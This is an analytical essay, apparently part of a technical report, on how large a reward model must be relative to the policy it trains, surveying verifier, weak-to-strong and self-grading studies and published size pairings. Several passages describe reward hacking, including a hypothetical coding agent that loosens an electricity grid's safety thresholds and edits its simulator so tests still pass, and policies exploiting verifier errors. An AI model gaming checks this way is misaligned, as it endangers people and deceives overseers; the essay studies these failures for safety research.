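Suppose no substitute is cheaper, so a developer who builds a larger policy must also enlarge the reward model. The fifth premise is that the reward model must grow in proportion to the policy, with $g = 1$. The main reason to doubt this is that recognizing a good answer can be easier than finding one. If judging answers gets harder more slowly than producing them does, the reward model can grow more slowly than the policy.

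### When checking is easier than solving

Checking a completed sudoku means confirming that each row, column and box contains every digit once and that the original clues are unchanged. This takes the same few steps however hard the puzzle is, while solving a hard one may require trying and abandoning many partial grids. A policy that learns to solve harder sudokus never needs a better checker, so $g = 0$.

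The capacity needed to judge a mathematical proof depends on how the proof is written. If it is in a formal language such as Lean, a fixed program can check every step, however hard the theorem was to prove. A proof in ordinary prose skips steps, and any skipped step may contain an error. The grader must know enough mathematics to fill in those steps, but it doesn't have to come up with the ideas that led to the proof. A grader of prose proofs must therefore improve as the proofs become more advanced, though perhaps more slowly than the policy.

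Some faults in a 500-page legal brief are easy to catch, such as a misquoted judgment or a case that doesn't exist. Omissions are much harder to catch. To notice that a brief leaves out its strongest argument, the grader has to find that argument, as the writer should have. Judging this part of the task therefore takes about as much capacity as doing it.

Advice on a career or a pension can be easy to judge ten years later, but training can't wait that long. A grader has to predict the consequences from the text alone, which takes the same skill as giving good advice. If the policy predicts better than the grader, the grader may mark down the better advice. A larger reward model doesn't solve this, because its labels come from people who also don't know how the advice will turn out.

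We can connect these examples to the growth exponent. Let $D$ be the difficulty of the tasks a policy can handle. Suppose that producing good answers takes $P = D^{m}$ parameters and judging them takes $R = c\,D^{j}$. Eliminating $D$ gives

$$R = c\,P^{\,j/m}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad g = \frac{j}{m}$$

If, for example, $m = 2$ and $j = 1$, the reward model grows as the square root of the policy. But if judging always takes a tenth of the parameters that producing takes, then $j = m$ and $g$ is 1. An experiment in which a small reward model works well for a large policy may therefore show only that $c$ is small.

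### Why training through a reward model helps

Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, use the difference between judging an answer and producing one to explain why reinforcement learning against a reward model works better than training a policy directly on the same comparisons. In theory, the reward model should add nothing. As in the derivation of DPO, one can recover a reward from its best policy, apart from a term that cancels in any comparison of two answers. A reward and its best policy therefore predict people's choices equally well. If the possible reward models and policies correspond in this way, finding the best reward model and then training on it gives the same policy as fitting the policy directly. A reward model also can't contain more information about preferences than the comparisons it learned from.

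In practice the two approaches gave different results. The researchers trained Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts and measured how often GPT-4o preferred the models' summaries to human-written ones. Direct training used DPO on the recorded comparisons. In online training, the policy wrote 25 new summaries of each post, a reward model ranked them, and the policy trained on the best and worst. The reward model was the same size as the policy and had been trained on the same comparisons.

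| Training | 1.4-billion policy | 2.8-billion policy |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Online, from the starting policy | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online, from the DPO policy | 59.3% | 59.4% |

Their explanation is that a good reward function for summaries is simpler than a good policy, and that neural networks learn simple functions from fewer examples. The reward model finds a simple rule that fits the comparisons. Reinforcement learning is then limited to policies that are best under some simple rule, which is a much smaller set than all policies. They give the example of a maze, where a reward model can learn what a good route is from some successful routes ranked above failed ones. Learning the best policy directly takes examples that settle which way to turn at every point.

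In a later version of the paper, Swamy and colleagues note an objection to this argument. Reward models are commonly at least as large as the policy, but the classical form of the argument assumes that the reward comes from a small set of functions. They reply that a network's size is distinct from the complexity of what it learns. Large networks trained in the usual way still tend to find simple functions, and making a network larger than necessary often doesn't increase the number of examples it needs. If they are right, the fact that developers use large reward models is not evidence that judging requires them.

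They also varied the size of the reward model. With policies of 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters, reward models of 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion gave almost the same best-of-n results, although the larger policy did better than the smaller one. The ratio of reward model size to policy size ranged from 0.2 to 4.9. This is direct evidence for a low exponent on this task, but only under light optimization, since the largest $n$ was 25, or about 2.3 nats. A reward model's errors matter more as optimization increases. The largest reward model was also only about five times the size of the smallest, so the benefit of size could be hard to detect if it follows the logarithm of parameter count, as Gao and colleagues found.

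The hypothesis also predicts when the reward model should stop helping, and two experiments tested this. In one, the policy wrote summaries of only two words, which makes producing an answer about as simple as judging it. Online training raised the win rate only from 21.9% to 23.2%. In the other, the reward was ROUGE-L, a score that counts how many words of a summary appear, in order, in a reference summary that the policy never sees. An exact grader would need to store every reference summary, and a model that had stored them could write them out. Online training gave no improvement, scoring 0.352 against 0.354 for DPO. On tasks like this one, judging an answer is as complex as producing it, so we should expect $g$ to be close to 1.

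DPO, in which the policy is also the reward model, is a poor guide to how much capacity judging needs. The policy has to rate each possible next token by how good the whole answer could become from there, which is as hard as writing the answer. A separate reward model rates only finished answers. When Swamy and colleagues made reward models add up token-by-token ratings, the models predicted held-out comparisons less accurately.

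### Pairing generators and verifiers of different sizes

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 models, called generators, to write solutions to school mathematics problems, and trained separate models, called verifiers, to predict whether a solution was correct. At test time the generator wrote 100 solutions and the verifier picked one. Adding the verifier helped about as much as making the generator 30 times larger. A large generator with a small verifier did significantly better than a small generator with a large verifier.

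The result suggests that parameters helped more in the generator than in the verifier, but it doesn't show how fast the verifier would have to grow. The researchers suspected that their verifiers relied on "relatively coarse heuristics" instead of checking the reasoning. Such shortcuts can work well until a generator produces solutions that exploit them. With a 6-billion-parameter verifier, results improved up to 400 solutions per problem (about 5 nats) and then got worse, which the researchers attribute to wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly.

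A more recent paper, *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), tested 15 models as both generators and verifiers. Fourteen had between 2 and 72 billion parameters, and the other was GPT-4o. The problems covered mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and all had known answers that the verifiers didn't see. As generators became stronger, verifiers accepted correct answers slightly more often but became much worse at rejecting wrong ones.

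The effect on a filtered set of answers is easy to calculate. If a generator is right with probability $p$, and the verifier accepts a fraction $t$ of correct answers and rejects a fraction $u$ of wrong ones, the share of accepted answers that are correct is

$$\frac{p\,t}{p\,t + (1-p)(1-u)}$$

In an invented example, a weak generator answers correctly half the time ($p = 0.5$), and a verifier accepts 90% of correct answers ($t = 0.9$) and rejects 80% of wrong ones ($u = 0.8$). Filtering raises accuracy from 50% to 82%. If a stronger generator has $p = 0.8$ and the same verifier rejects only half of its wrong answers, accuracy rises from 80% to 88%, a gain of 8 points instead of 32. The verifier would have to improve to keep rejecting 80% of the wrong answers, so $g$ is above zero for problems like these.

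The study gives less support to the idea that reward models must grow in step with policies. A verifier's accuracy generally rose with its ability to solve the problems, but the relationship was close to linear only for problems of medium difficulty. On easy problems, extra ability made little difference. With strong generators, and on the easiest and hardest problems, Zhou and colleagues found cases where GPT-4o was no more useful as a verifier than a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The verifiers were general-purpose models prompted to verify, and no policy was trained against them, so the study measures how well they spot ordinary mistakes, not how well they resist exploitation.

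Correcting a mistake seems to take more capacity than noticing it. *Efficient Real-time Refinement of Language Model Text Generation* (2025) describes a system in which one model checks text as another writes it, and a refiner rewrites the faulty parts. When the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model was both verifier and refiner, the answers did not improve or got worse. They improved most when Mistral was the verifier and GPT-4o was the refiner. The study also reports that larger verifiers were unnecessary, but the two it compared seem to have had 7 and 8 billion parameters, too small a difference to show much about size.

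### Weak supervisors and strong models

A small reward model would be less of a problem if a strong policy learned what the reward model was meant to reward and ignored its mistakes. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested a related possibility at OpenAI. They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels and used it to label new examples. They then fine-tuned a much larger model on those imperfect labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on correct labels. They measured success as the performance gap recovered:

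$$\mathrm{PGR} = \frac{\text{strong model on weak labels} - \text{weak model}}{\text{strong model on correct labels} - \text{weak model}}$$

If the weak model has 60% accuracy and the strong model would reach 75% with correct labels, a PGR of 50% means the strong model reaches 67.5% with the weak model's labels. A PGR of 10% means it reaches only 61.5%.

The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and their pretraining compute differed by up to seven orders of magnitude. On 22 language-understanding tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. Results were worst in reward modelling, where the models learned to predict human preferences from the data used to train ChatGPT's reward models. On this task, the strong models usually recovered about 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20%, even when the weak supervisor was only moderately smaller.

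Methods that worked elsewhere did little for reward modelling. Using a chain of models, each supervising a slightly larger one, helped on chess puzzles but not on reward modelling. A training term that rewarded confident disagreement with the weak labels raised the median performance gap recovered (PGR) on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% when the difference in model size was largest. For reward modelling, the best method was to fine-tune the strong model without labels first, and even then a large performance gap remained. Strong reward models also overfitted to the weak supervisor's errors. When the difference in size was large, accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data.

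The student in this experiment is a large reward model, so using it would not save any scoring compute. The experiment tests whether a large model can correct a small model's errors about what people prefer, and on this task it mostly could not. Burns and colleagues did not study reinforcement learning, where the problem could be worse, because a policy gains reward by finding more of the supervisor's errors, while a student trained on labels only copies them.

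Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, repeated the reward-modelling experiment with open models, using reward models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters to supervise ones of 8 billion. They also tested the larger models on preference datasets they had not been trained on. An 8-billion Qwen model trained on a smaller model's labels for one harmlessness dataset beat its supervisor by 1.48 percentage points on that dataset, but by only 0.52 on another. In other cases the larger model did worse than its supervisor on new data. This matters for training because a reward model must also score unfamiliar answers as the policy changes.

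The researchers reduced the problem by penalizing the student when its internal representations moved too far from those of the pretrained model. This method was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons, but one student still fell 2.61 points below its supervisor on a new dataset. When the task was judging harmlessness on familiar data, a different method reached a PGR of 1,537.5%. A PGR this high is possible only when the denominator is tiny, so the 1.7-billion-parameter model must have been almost as accurate on this task as the 8-billion-parameter model trained on correct labels.

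Other follow-ups suggest that what the strong model has already learned matters more than the size of its supervisor. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) gives a theoretical account for reward models, but it assumes that pretraining has already taught the strong model which features matter for each task, so weak labels only have to bring out that knowledge. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that the policy's properties before training mainly determined whether reinforcement learning succeeded with scarce data, noisy rewards or proxy rewards. Policies whose written reasoning supported their answers generalized, while others memorized. A better policy might therefore be able to learn from a weaker grader, which would lower $g$.

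Weak supervision also worked to some extent on longer tasks. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025), strong models trained on a weak model's attempts at interactive tasks, such as online shopping, reached up to 39.4% of the performance of a model trained on expert examples. In one pairing, a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters supervised a stronger, newer Llama 3 model with 8 billion. Because a newer model can be stronger with fewer parameters, an exponent measured across model generations would mix the effects of size and better pretraining.

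### What a stronger policy can reach

A reward model may need to grow in step with its policy, or faster, because a stronger policy writes answers unlike those the reward model learned from and may search for ones the reward model overrates. Suppose the reward model badly overrates a fraction $\varepsilon$ of possible answers. A policy that effectively searches through $n$ answers will probably find one of them once $n$ exceeds $1/\varepsilon$, so the tolerable $\varepsilon$ shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. If $\varepsilon$ falls with reward model size as $R^{-s}$ and $n$ grows with policy size as $P^{q}$, the reward model has to grow as $P^{\,q/s}$. With the invented values $q = 1$ and $s = 1/2$, the exponent $g = q/s$ is 2, and a policy 10 times larger needs a reward model 100 times larger. Nobody has measured $q$ or $s$ for policies that deliberately look for the reward model's errors.

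A second argument concerns how completely a reward must describe what people want. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) considers a designer whose true preferences assign a reward $r^*$ between −1 and 1 to each outcome, meaning the whole course of events that follows from a system's behaviour. The designer gives the system a proxy reward $\hat r$, fixed in advance. The system learns how its environment works and then chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

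They compare this system with two others. One acts without any knowledge of its environment or of what people want, like an untrained robot that falls over and lies on the floor. Its best possible average true reward is $V_0$. The other is highly capable but pursues a goal unrelated to human preferences. Even with the best such goal, its average true reward $\overline V$ may be much lower than $V_0$, because a capable system could rearrange the world to suit an arbitrary goal. A catastrophe is an average true reward below a threshold $V^\dagger$, which lies between $\overline V + \overline\sigma/2$ and $V_0$, where $\overline\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the second system's true reward.

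Their main theorem says that avoiding catastrophe requires

$$I(r^*; \hat r) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p_{\text{att}}}\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(\overline V + \overline\sigma/2)\right)$$

The left side is the information, in bits, that the proxy contains about the true preferences. On the right, $\mathrm{Bern}(v)$ is a coin that lands heads with probability $v$, and the divergence measures how different the two coins are. The attainability $p_{\text{att}}$ is the highest chance that a system with full knowledge of its environment could have of bringing about any single outcome.

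With the invented values $V^\dagger = 0.5$ and $\overline V + \overline\sigma/2 = 0.001$, the divergence is about 4 bits. The proxy then needs at least 4 million bits if $p_{\text{att}}$ is one in a million, and at least 4 billion if it is one in a billion.

A simplified case shows why. The possible outcomes are divided at random into $L = 1/p_{\text{att}}$ groups, only one of which will turn out to be attainable. The system will choose the outcome in that group with the highest proxy reward. The designer doesn't know which group it will be, so the proxy has to give a safe outcome the highest reward in most groups. If the rewards of different outcomes are unrelated, the proxy needs about 4 bits per group, or about $4L$ bits in total.

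In one example, a coding agent maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them and edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. A designer can fix any loophole after discovering it, but there may be too many to list in advance.

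The theorem is about information and implies little about parameters. At 16 bits per parameter, 4 billion bits fit into 250 million parameters, so an ordinary reward model could store them. Obtaining them is harder. If the designer chooses pairs of outcomes without regard to the true preferences, each comparison supplies at most one bit. The resulting minimum number of comparisons, like the data bound that Aouad and colleagues derived, doesn't fall when a developer enlarges the reward model. Some of the bits could come from pretraining, since text that people write reflects what they want.

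The bound also doesn't give a growth exponent, because it doesn't include the size of the policy and the system it describes already optimizes perfectly. Greater capability could lower the bound, because a system that can bring about more outcomes in the same environment has a higher $p_{\text{att}}$. The bound is large when there are very many possible outcomes and the designer can't tell which will be attainable. It therefore doesn't prove that every increase in capability requires a more complete objective.

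In another theorem, they add a KL penalty that keeps the system close to how it would act without knowledge. Under a mild condition, they prove that for any amount of information, however small, some proxy and some penalty give better results than acting without knowledge. Weak optimization can therefore be useful with a very incomplete proxy, while unlimited optimization may need a nearly complete one. This agrees with the premise that more optimization requires a better reward model. The theorems don't show how the requirement rises between these extremes, so they don't determine $g$.

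The bound also depends on the assumption that the rewards of different outcomes are unrelated, but a real reward model generalizes across outcomes. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to outcomes that fall into known groups, where every outcome in a group has the same reward. The bound then depends on how attainable each group is. They argue that this barely lowers the bound, because similar outcomes are probably attainable or unattainable together. That is plausible for narrow groups but not for broad ones. If one group contained every outcome where the grid keeps running safely, a capable system could almost certainly reach it, and the bound would fall to a few bits. How much information a safe reward needs therefore depends on how simply human preferences can be described, which the theorem leaves open.

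The theorem also assumes that the designer specifies the reward once. The researchers suggest continuing to learn people's preferences while the system acts, but leave analyzing this to future work.

### Growth exponents for different tasks

The table gives the growth exponent that each argument supports, along with the tasks it applies to.

| Task | What the grader has to do | Growth exponent | Basis |
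|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku, formal proofs | Run a fixed check | 0 | Follows from the task |
| Short summaries | Recognize a good short text | Close to 0 from 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters | Best-of-n experiments with light optimization |
| Mathematics without an answer key | Find increasingly subtle errors | Above 0, probably below 1 | Verifier experiments, but no measured exponent |
| Finding what a long brief omits | Do much of the writer's work | About 1 | The ROUGE-L experiment and the argument above |
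| Answers from a policy that searches for errors | Make overrated answers ever rarer | Possibly above 1 | Argument only |
| Advice with effects in ten years | Predict the effects | No exponent is enough | Labels don't contain the outcome |

A general-purpose assistant does many of these tasks, and a single reward model has to be large enough for the most demanding one. Suppose that summaries need a reward model of $\sqrt{P}$ billion parameters for a policy of $P$ billion, while legal briefs need $0.05P$ billion. For a policy of 100 billion, summaries need 10 billion parameters and briefs need 5 billion, so summaries determine the reward model's size. Above 400 billion, briefs need the larger reward model, and it has to grow in step with the policy. In the long run, the task with the highest exponent determines how fast a shared reward model has to grow, even if that task is a small part of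 what the assistant does. A developer can avoid this by using a separate reward model for each kind of task, so that only the one for briefs has to grow in step with the policy.

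## Which grader sizes developers pair with which policies

Developers had to choose reward model sizes before anyone had tried to measure how large a reward model needs to be. Their published choices range from a reward model almost 190 times smaller than its policy to one 4,000 times larger.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes three InstructGPT policies that OpenAI trained against a single reward model. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports experiments in which Anthropic trained policies of seven sizes, each once against one large reward model and once against a reward model of the policy's own size. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta turned copies of its chat models into reward models. *DeepSpeed-Chat* (Yao, Yazdani Aminabadi and colleagues, 2023) presents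 Microsoft software whose example scripts give every policy the same tiny reward model. Wang and colleagues at Nvidia trained small policies against one large reward model. *RLSR* (2025) used a frozen copy of the policy as its grader.

The table gives sizes in billions of parameters.

| Year | Source | Policy | Grader | Size ratio | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | InstructGPT (OpenAI) | 1.3, 6, 175 | 6 | 4.6, 1, 0.034 | Stable training, less compute, easier comparison of policies |
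| 2022 | Bai and colleagues (Anthropic) | Seven sizes, 0.013 to 52 | 52 | 4,000 down to 1 | Test of robustness |
| 2022 | Bai and colleagues (Anthropic) | Seven sizes, 0.013 to 52 | Same as policy | 1 | Test of robustness |
| 2023 | *Llama 2* (Meta) | 7, 13, 34, 70 | Two, each begun from a chat model | 1 if the chat model is the policy's size | Grader should know what the policy knows |
| 2023 | Yao and colleagues (Microsoft) | 1.3, 13, 66 | 0.35 | 0.27, 0.027, 0.005 | None for this size, but memory named as a major cost |
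| 2024 | Hou and colleagues (Tsinghua, Zhipu AI) | 9 | 9, 32 | 1, 3.6 | Test of reward model size |
| 2025 | *RLSR* | 7 | Frozen copy, 7 | 1 | Learning without outside feedback |
| 2025 | Wang and colleagues (Nvidia) | 8, 14 | 72 | 9, 5.1 | Steadier training, better scores on unfamiliar answers |

These are all open publications. The largest policy in the table has 175 billion parameters, and Hou and colleagues also trained one of about 200 billion. Anthropic gave exact sizes in 2022 but publishes none for Claude, and Google publishes none for Gemini, as *DRACO* (2026), a paper on training agents, points out. Outsiders can't calculate a ratio without the policy's size.

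Parameter counts are also ambiguous for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Qwen3-235B-A22B, for instance, has 235 billion parameters in total but uses about 22 billion per token. As a grader for an 8-billion-parameter policy, it would be about 29 times the policy's size by total parameters and 2.8 times by active ones. The total determines how much memory the grader needs, and the active count largely determines how much computation it uses per token.

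### One small scorer for every policy

OpenAI used a 6-billion-parameter reward model partly because of its learning algorithm, PPO. PPO needs a value function, a network that predicts, while the policy is still writing, how well the finished answer will score. OpenAI initialized this network from the reward model, so a 175-billion-parameter reward model would have required a value function of the same size, and the two together would have greatly increased the compute PPO needs. Reward models of that size could reach a lower validation loss, but their training was less stable, which made them a poor starting point for the value function. In preliminary experiments, the 6-billion-parameter models trained stably and "led to equally strong PPO models".

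The choice of algorithm can greatly change how much memory the weights need. At two bytes per parameter, a 175-billion-parameter policy and its frozen reference copy take up 700 gigabytes. Adding a reward model and a value function with 6 billion parameters each brings the total to 724 gigabytes. If each had 175 billion parameters, the total would be 1,400 gigabytes. Training needs more memory than this because the optimizer stores extra numbers for every parameter it adjusts.

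Some of these savings matter less now. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Nvidia used, has no value function, because it compares each answer with the average of a group of answers to the same prompt. Nvidia also dropped the KL penalty, so it didn't need a reference copy of the policy. With both changes, a 175-billion-parameter policy and an equally large reward model would take up 700 gigabytes, slightly less than OpenAI's setup with a 6-billion-parameter reward model.

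A small reward model also made sense if labels limited quality more than size did. In a test at OpenAI, reward models predicted labelers' choices correctly 72.4% of the time, and two labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Bai and colleagues fitted a formula to the accuracy of their own reward models on helpfulness data:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 0.72 + 0.007\,\log\frac{R}{10^{11}} + 0.015\,\log\frac{D}{80{,}000}$$

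Increasing the number of comparisons ($D$) tenfold adds about twice as much accuracy as increasing the number of parameters ($R$) tenfold, so a developer who cared mainly about accuracy might reasonably spend extra money on comparison labels.

Yao and colleagues used the smallest reward model relative to its policy, with 350 million parameters for a policy of 66 billion. They describe the reward model as "usually smaller" than the policy and name the memory for several model copies as one of the two main burdens of the reinforcement learning stage. They measured speed and cost, but illustrated quality with only a sample conversation and didn't compare the result with a policy trained against a larger reward model. Their scripts show that the software runs with this pairing, but not that the pairing is a good one.

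Memory can also limit the size of the policy instead of the reward model. *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (2025) used policies of only 1 and 3 billion parameters because holding the reward model and the policy together during PPO required so much GPU memory. A high ratio of reward model size to policy size in an academic paper may therefore reflect the laboratory's limited hardware.

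### Reward models the size of the policy

Building the reward model from the policy's starting checkpoint is convenient because that checkpoint is already pretrained. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* describes using the same architecture, and often the same checkpoint, for both models as standard practice. It also says reward models are commonly at least as large as the policy, whereas Yao and colleagues had said they were usually smaller. Neither source gives a count, so it isn't clear whether practice changed or the researchers knew different parts of the field.

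Another reason Meta started from chat models was to give the reward model the same knowledge as the policy. If the policy has learned when a certain bridge opened and the reward model hasn't, the reward model can't tell the correct year from an invented one, and it may score a confident invention higher than an honest answer that expresses some doubt. Training would then teach the policy to invent answers. *Llama 2* warns that such a mismatch could favour hallucinations.

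This argument is about knowledge, which parameter count measures only roughly. A reward model can be larger than the policy and still contain less knowledge about a topic if its pretraining data are older. Building both from the same model family can even hurt. Nvidia built its policies from Qwen3 models but found that Qwen3 made worse reward models than the older Qwen2.5. A 14-billion-parameter reward model based on Qwen2.5 reached 93.2% accuracy on RewardBench. One based on Qwen3 reached 91.7% with its reasoning mode off and 46.4% with it on, which is worse than guessing. Wang and colleagues suspect that Qwen3's training had focused on mathematics and code at the expense of general preferences.

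The smaller Llama 2 policies are also less clearly matched to their reward models than the approach suggests. In the main stages, Meta sampled several answers per prompt from the 70-billion-parameter model only and used a reward model to pick the best. It then trained the 7-, 13- and 34-billion-parameter models on those answers. The size ratio between a small policy and its own reward model therefore describes only the later PPO stage.

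Anthropic's experiments are the most direct test of equal sizes in the table. Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half and trained one set of reward models on each half, one for training policies and the other for checking them. In every case the two scores agreed early in training and later diverged, with the training score higher. When each policy trained against a reward model of its own size, the small policies scored poorly on a 52-billion-parameter checking model. They did better when trained against a 52-billion-parameter reward model, even though answers from larger models made up almost all of its training data.

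The small matched pairs failed, while OpenAI succeeded with a ratio of 0.034. This suggests that a reward model's absolute size matters more than its ratio to the policy. If the ratio were decisive, a 13-million-parameter policy with a 13-million-parameter reward model should have done better than a 175-billion policy with a 6-billion one. The comparison is only suggestive because the two companies used different data and judged success differently. Some of Anthropic's small policies were also hard to train for other reasons, and the researchers stopped several unstable runs early.

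However, one observation in the same paper may support growing reward models in step with policies. On summaries written by a 6-billion-parameter model, reward model accuracy changed sharply somewhere between 200 million and 13 billion parameters, rather than rising smoothly with size. Bai and colleagues speculate that this may be related to the size of the model that wrote the summaries. If a reward model has to be roughly as large as the writer to judge its writing well, the two should grow together. A single jump in one dataset is weak evidence for this, and the researchers did not test writers of other sizes.

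### One large scorer for small policies

Wang and colleagues chose a 72-billion-parameter reward model for policies with 8 and 14 billion parameters. It had performed best in their comparison of sizes, made training more stable, and handled answers unlike its training data better.

Nvidia used the nine-to-one ratio successfully on only a narrow set of grading tasks, since it kept the large reward model off tasks it might judge badly. It used only prompts from the reward model's own preference data, because unfamiliar prompts often made training unstable or caused it to collapse. It excluded mathematics and competitive programming because programs can check those answers more reliably. In an early experiment that included mathematics prompts, accuracy on the AIME 2025 competition problems fell by 2%. The reward model normally scored only the final answer and was given the reasoning only when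 the policy failed to finish it. A separate rule penalized answers that mixed languages.

Even so, the policies got worse at following precise instructions. IFEval tests requirements that a program can check, such as a word limit. During training against the reward model, the 8-billion-parameter reasoning model's score fell from 66.3 to 45.5, and the 14-billion model's fell from 69.8 to 56.2. Wang and colleagues explain that the reward model encouraged qualities people like in an answer, which can conflict with strict constraints. Part of the problem may therefore come from the preference data, and a larger reward model trained on the same data would not necessarily fix it. A later stage, in which programs checked whether answers followed the instructions, more than made up the loss, and the finished 8-billion model scored 83.7.

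Nvidia could choose this ratio because anyone could download Qwen2.5-72B. The developer of the largest model has no model nine times larger to use as a grader. It would have to pretrain one, and if that model turned out well, the developer would probably want to sell it instead of the smaller one. The larger model would then need a grader of its own. A ratio of nine is therefore practical only for policies well below the frontier.

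A frontier developer can still train its smaller models with a grader larger than they are, much as Meta trained its smaller Llama 2 models on answers from the 70-billion-parameter one. For its largest model, the developer can only use a grader of the same size or smaller, possibly one that reasons at length before giving a verdict.

### Policies that grade themselves

The simplest grader for a frontier model is the model itself. The developer prompts the policy, or a copy of it, to judge answers instead of writing them. This requires no second pretraining run or outside judge, and the grader has all the policy's knowledge. *AudioRSI* (2026), which trains a model to reason about sound, argues that grading with a copy of the policy removes the external judge and keeps the grading standard close to the policy's own ability.

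In that method, the policy writes $K$ lines of reasoning for each question, and the copy compares them in pairs. Each line's self-critique score is the average result of its comparisons with the other $K-1$. The total reward is

$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{outcome}} + \alpha\,R_{\text{self-critique}}$$

where $R_{\text{outcome}}$ depends on whether the final answer is correct and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the self-critique. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0 and $\alpha$ is 0.5. If a comparison gives 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, a wrong answer with excellent reasoning earns at most 0.5, so it can never outrank a correct answer. The copy decides only between lines of reasoning that the answer check treats as equal. Its errors do limited damage, but the method also doesn't show how well a policy could grade itself without the check.

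Developers who use self-grading also have to decide when to update the grader. In *RLSR*, Qwen 2.5, a 7-billion-parameter model, wrote integration problems for itself, and a frozen copy of it graded the solutions without any tools. The trained model solved 43% of problems from the MIT Integration Bee, a student contest, which was 8% better than before training and slightly ahead of GPT-4o at 42%. Progress then stopped, and the researchers attribute this to the grader, which they never updated. But progress would also have stopped if the policy had reached its own limit, so the experiment can't settle the cause.

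*What Is Missing* (2026), which bases ratings on a judge's comments about what an answer leaves out, compares a frozen judge with one that changes along with the policy. The researchers hypothesized that the changing judge would be less stable because its standards shift as the policy trains. *AudioRSI* periodically refreshes its copy of the policy. All of these graders have a size ratio of 1, but a frozen copy falls further behind the policy with every step, while a refreshed one keeps up.

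The evidence on the accuracy of self-judgment is mixed. *StraTA* (2026) gives an agent an extra reward based on which of its own steps it judges problematic. Over the first 50 training steps, the agent's agreement with GPT-5.5's judgments rose from 72.6% to 90.1%. F1, a measure that balances missed errors against false alarms, rose less, from 77.1% to 84.9%. Part of the gain in agreement could come from the agent making fewer mistakes, since good steps are often easier to judge. The researchers also had GPT-5.5 check 200 attempts at each of two tasks for signs that the agent was only pretending to follow its plan, and concluded that self-judgment was reliable in practice.

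*S3Gym* (2026) compared models' scores for their own moves in games with the rewards the games gave, and found the scores only partly reliable. They were more reliable when the result of a move was immediately visible than when the reward depended on hidden rules, an opponent's strategy or the exact position of many objects. In those harder cases, a judge must work out what will happen next, which is much of what a good player does.

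*DRACO* normally uses GPT-5.4 to judge an agent's work, and a variant uses the policy instead. To compare the two judges, the researchers took GPT-5.4's requests from a training run and sent each one to the version of the policy one step older than the version being judged. Both judges therefore answered the same requests, whereas in two separate runs each judge would have shaped a different policy. The policy agreed well with GPT-5.4 on one of the judge's three jobs. The researchers stress that the test measures agreement, not correctness, and that the self-judge in their main results may agree more often because it reasons before answering.

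When a policy grades its own outputs, the grader is always the same size as the policy, so the two grow in step. As with DPO, this fixes the growth exponent at 1 without showing that good training needs an exponent of 1. A successful self-grading run shows only that a grader of equal size was enough for that run. A grader half the size might have worked as well, and one twice the size might have worked better.

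In self-grading, the grader also shares the policy's errors. If the policy treats a false claim as true, its copy probably does too and will not penalize answers that repeat it. A separate reward model of the same size would make at least some different mistakes, so a size ratio of 1 may be less safe with a copy than with a separate model.

### How much weight these choices deserve

The published pairings can't be used to estimate a growth exponent. OpenAI, Microsoft and Nvidia each used one reward model for several policies, so $g = 0$ within each project, although their ratios differ by a factor of more than a thousand. Self-grading and Anthropic's matched pairs give $g = 1$ by design. Comparing across companies is no better. Going from OpenAI's largest policy and its reward model to Nvidia's gives

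$$g = \frac{\log(72/6)}{\log(14/175)} \approx -1$$

which would mean that smaller policies need larger reward models. The number reflects two companies with different budgets and different models at hand, and has nothing to do with what training requires.

Small reward models also succeeded under light optimization. OpenAI trained each InstructGPT policy on 256,000 answers to about 31,000 prompts, or roughly eight answers per prompt in total. Its KL penalty had a weight of 0.02, so a drift of 50 nats lowered the reward by one point, enough to cancel the score advantage of an answer preferred 73% of the time. Anthropic used a weight of 0.001, so the same drift lowered the reward by 0.05 points. OpenAI's penalty therefore pushed policies much more strongly to stay where the small reward model was accurate. Training the same 175-billion-parameter policy for longer, or with a weaker penalty,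 might have exposed errors that a larger reward model would not have made.

*Llama 2* policies trained for only 200 to 400 PPO steps, and the researchers used separate test prompts to decide when to stop. They also collected more than 1.4 million comparisons and retrained their reward models as new comparisons arrived, through five versions of the policy. They saw no sign that the reward had diverged from quality and suggested that this retraining may have helped. Anthropic also retrained its reward models, and tested the benefit with two policies of 52 billion parameters, each with a reward model trained on about 44,000 comparisons. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy whose comparisons included answers from more recent policies. When a pairing succeeds alongside retraining, early stopping and large amounts of data, the success can't be attributed entirely to its size ratio.

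Labelers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, which shows that training against a small reward model was far better than not training, but not how much better the policy would have been with a larger one. OpenAI's preliminary experiments addressed this, but the published account gives no scores for them. Hou and colleagues published a comparison of reward model sizes and call a larger one cost-effective, though they describe its gains as modest.

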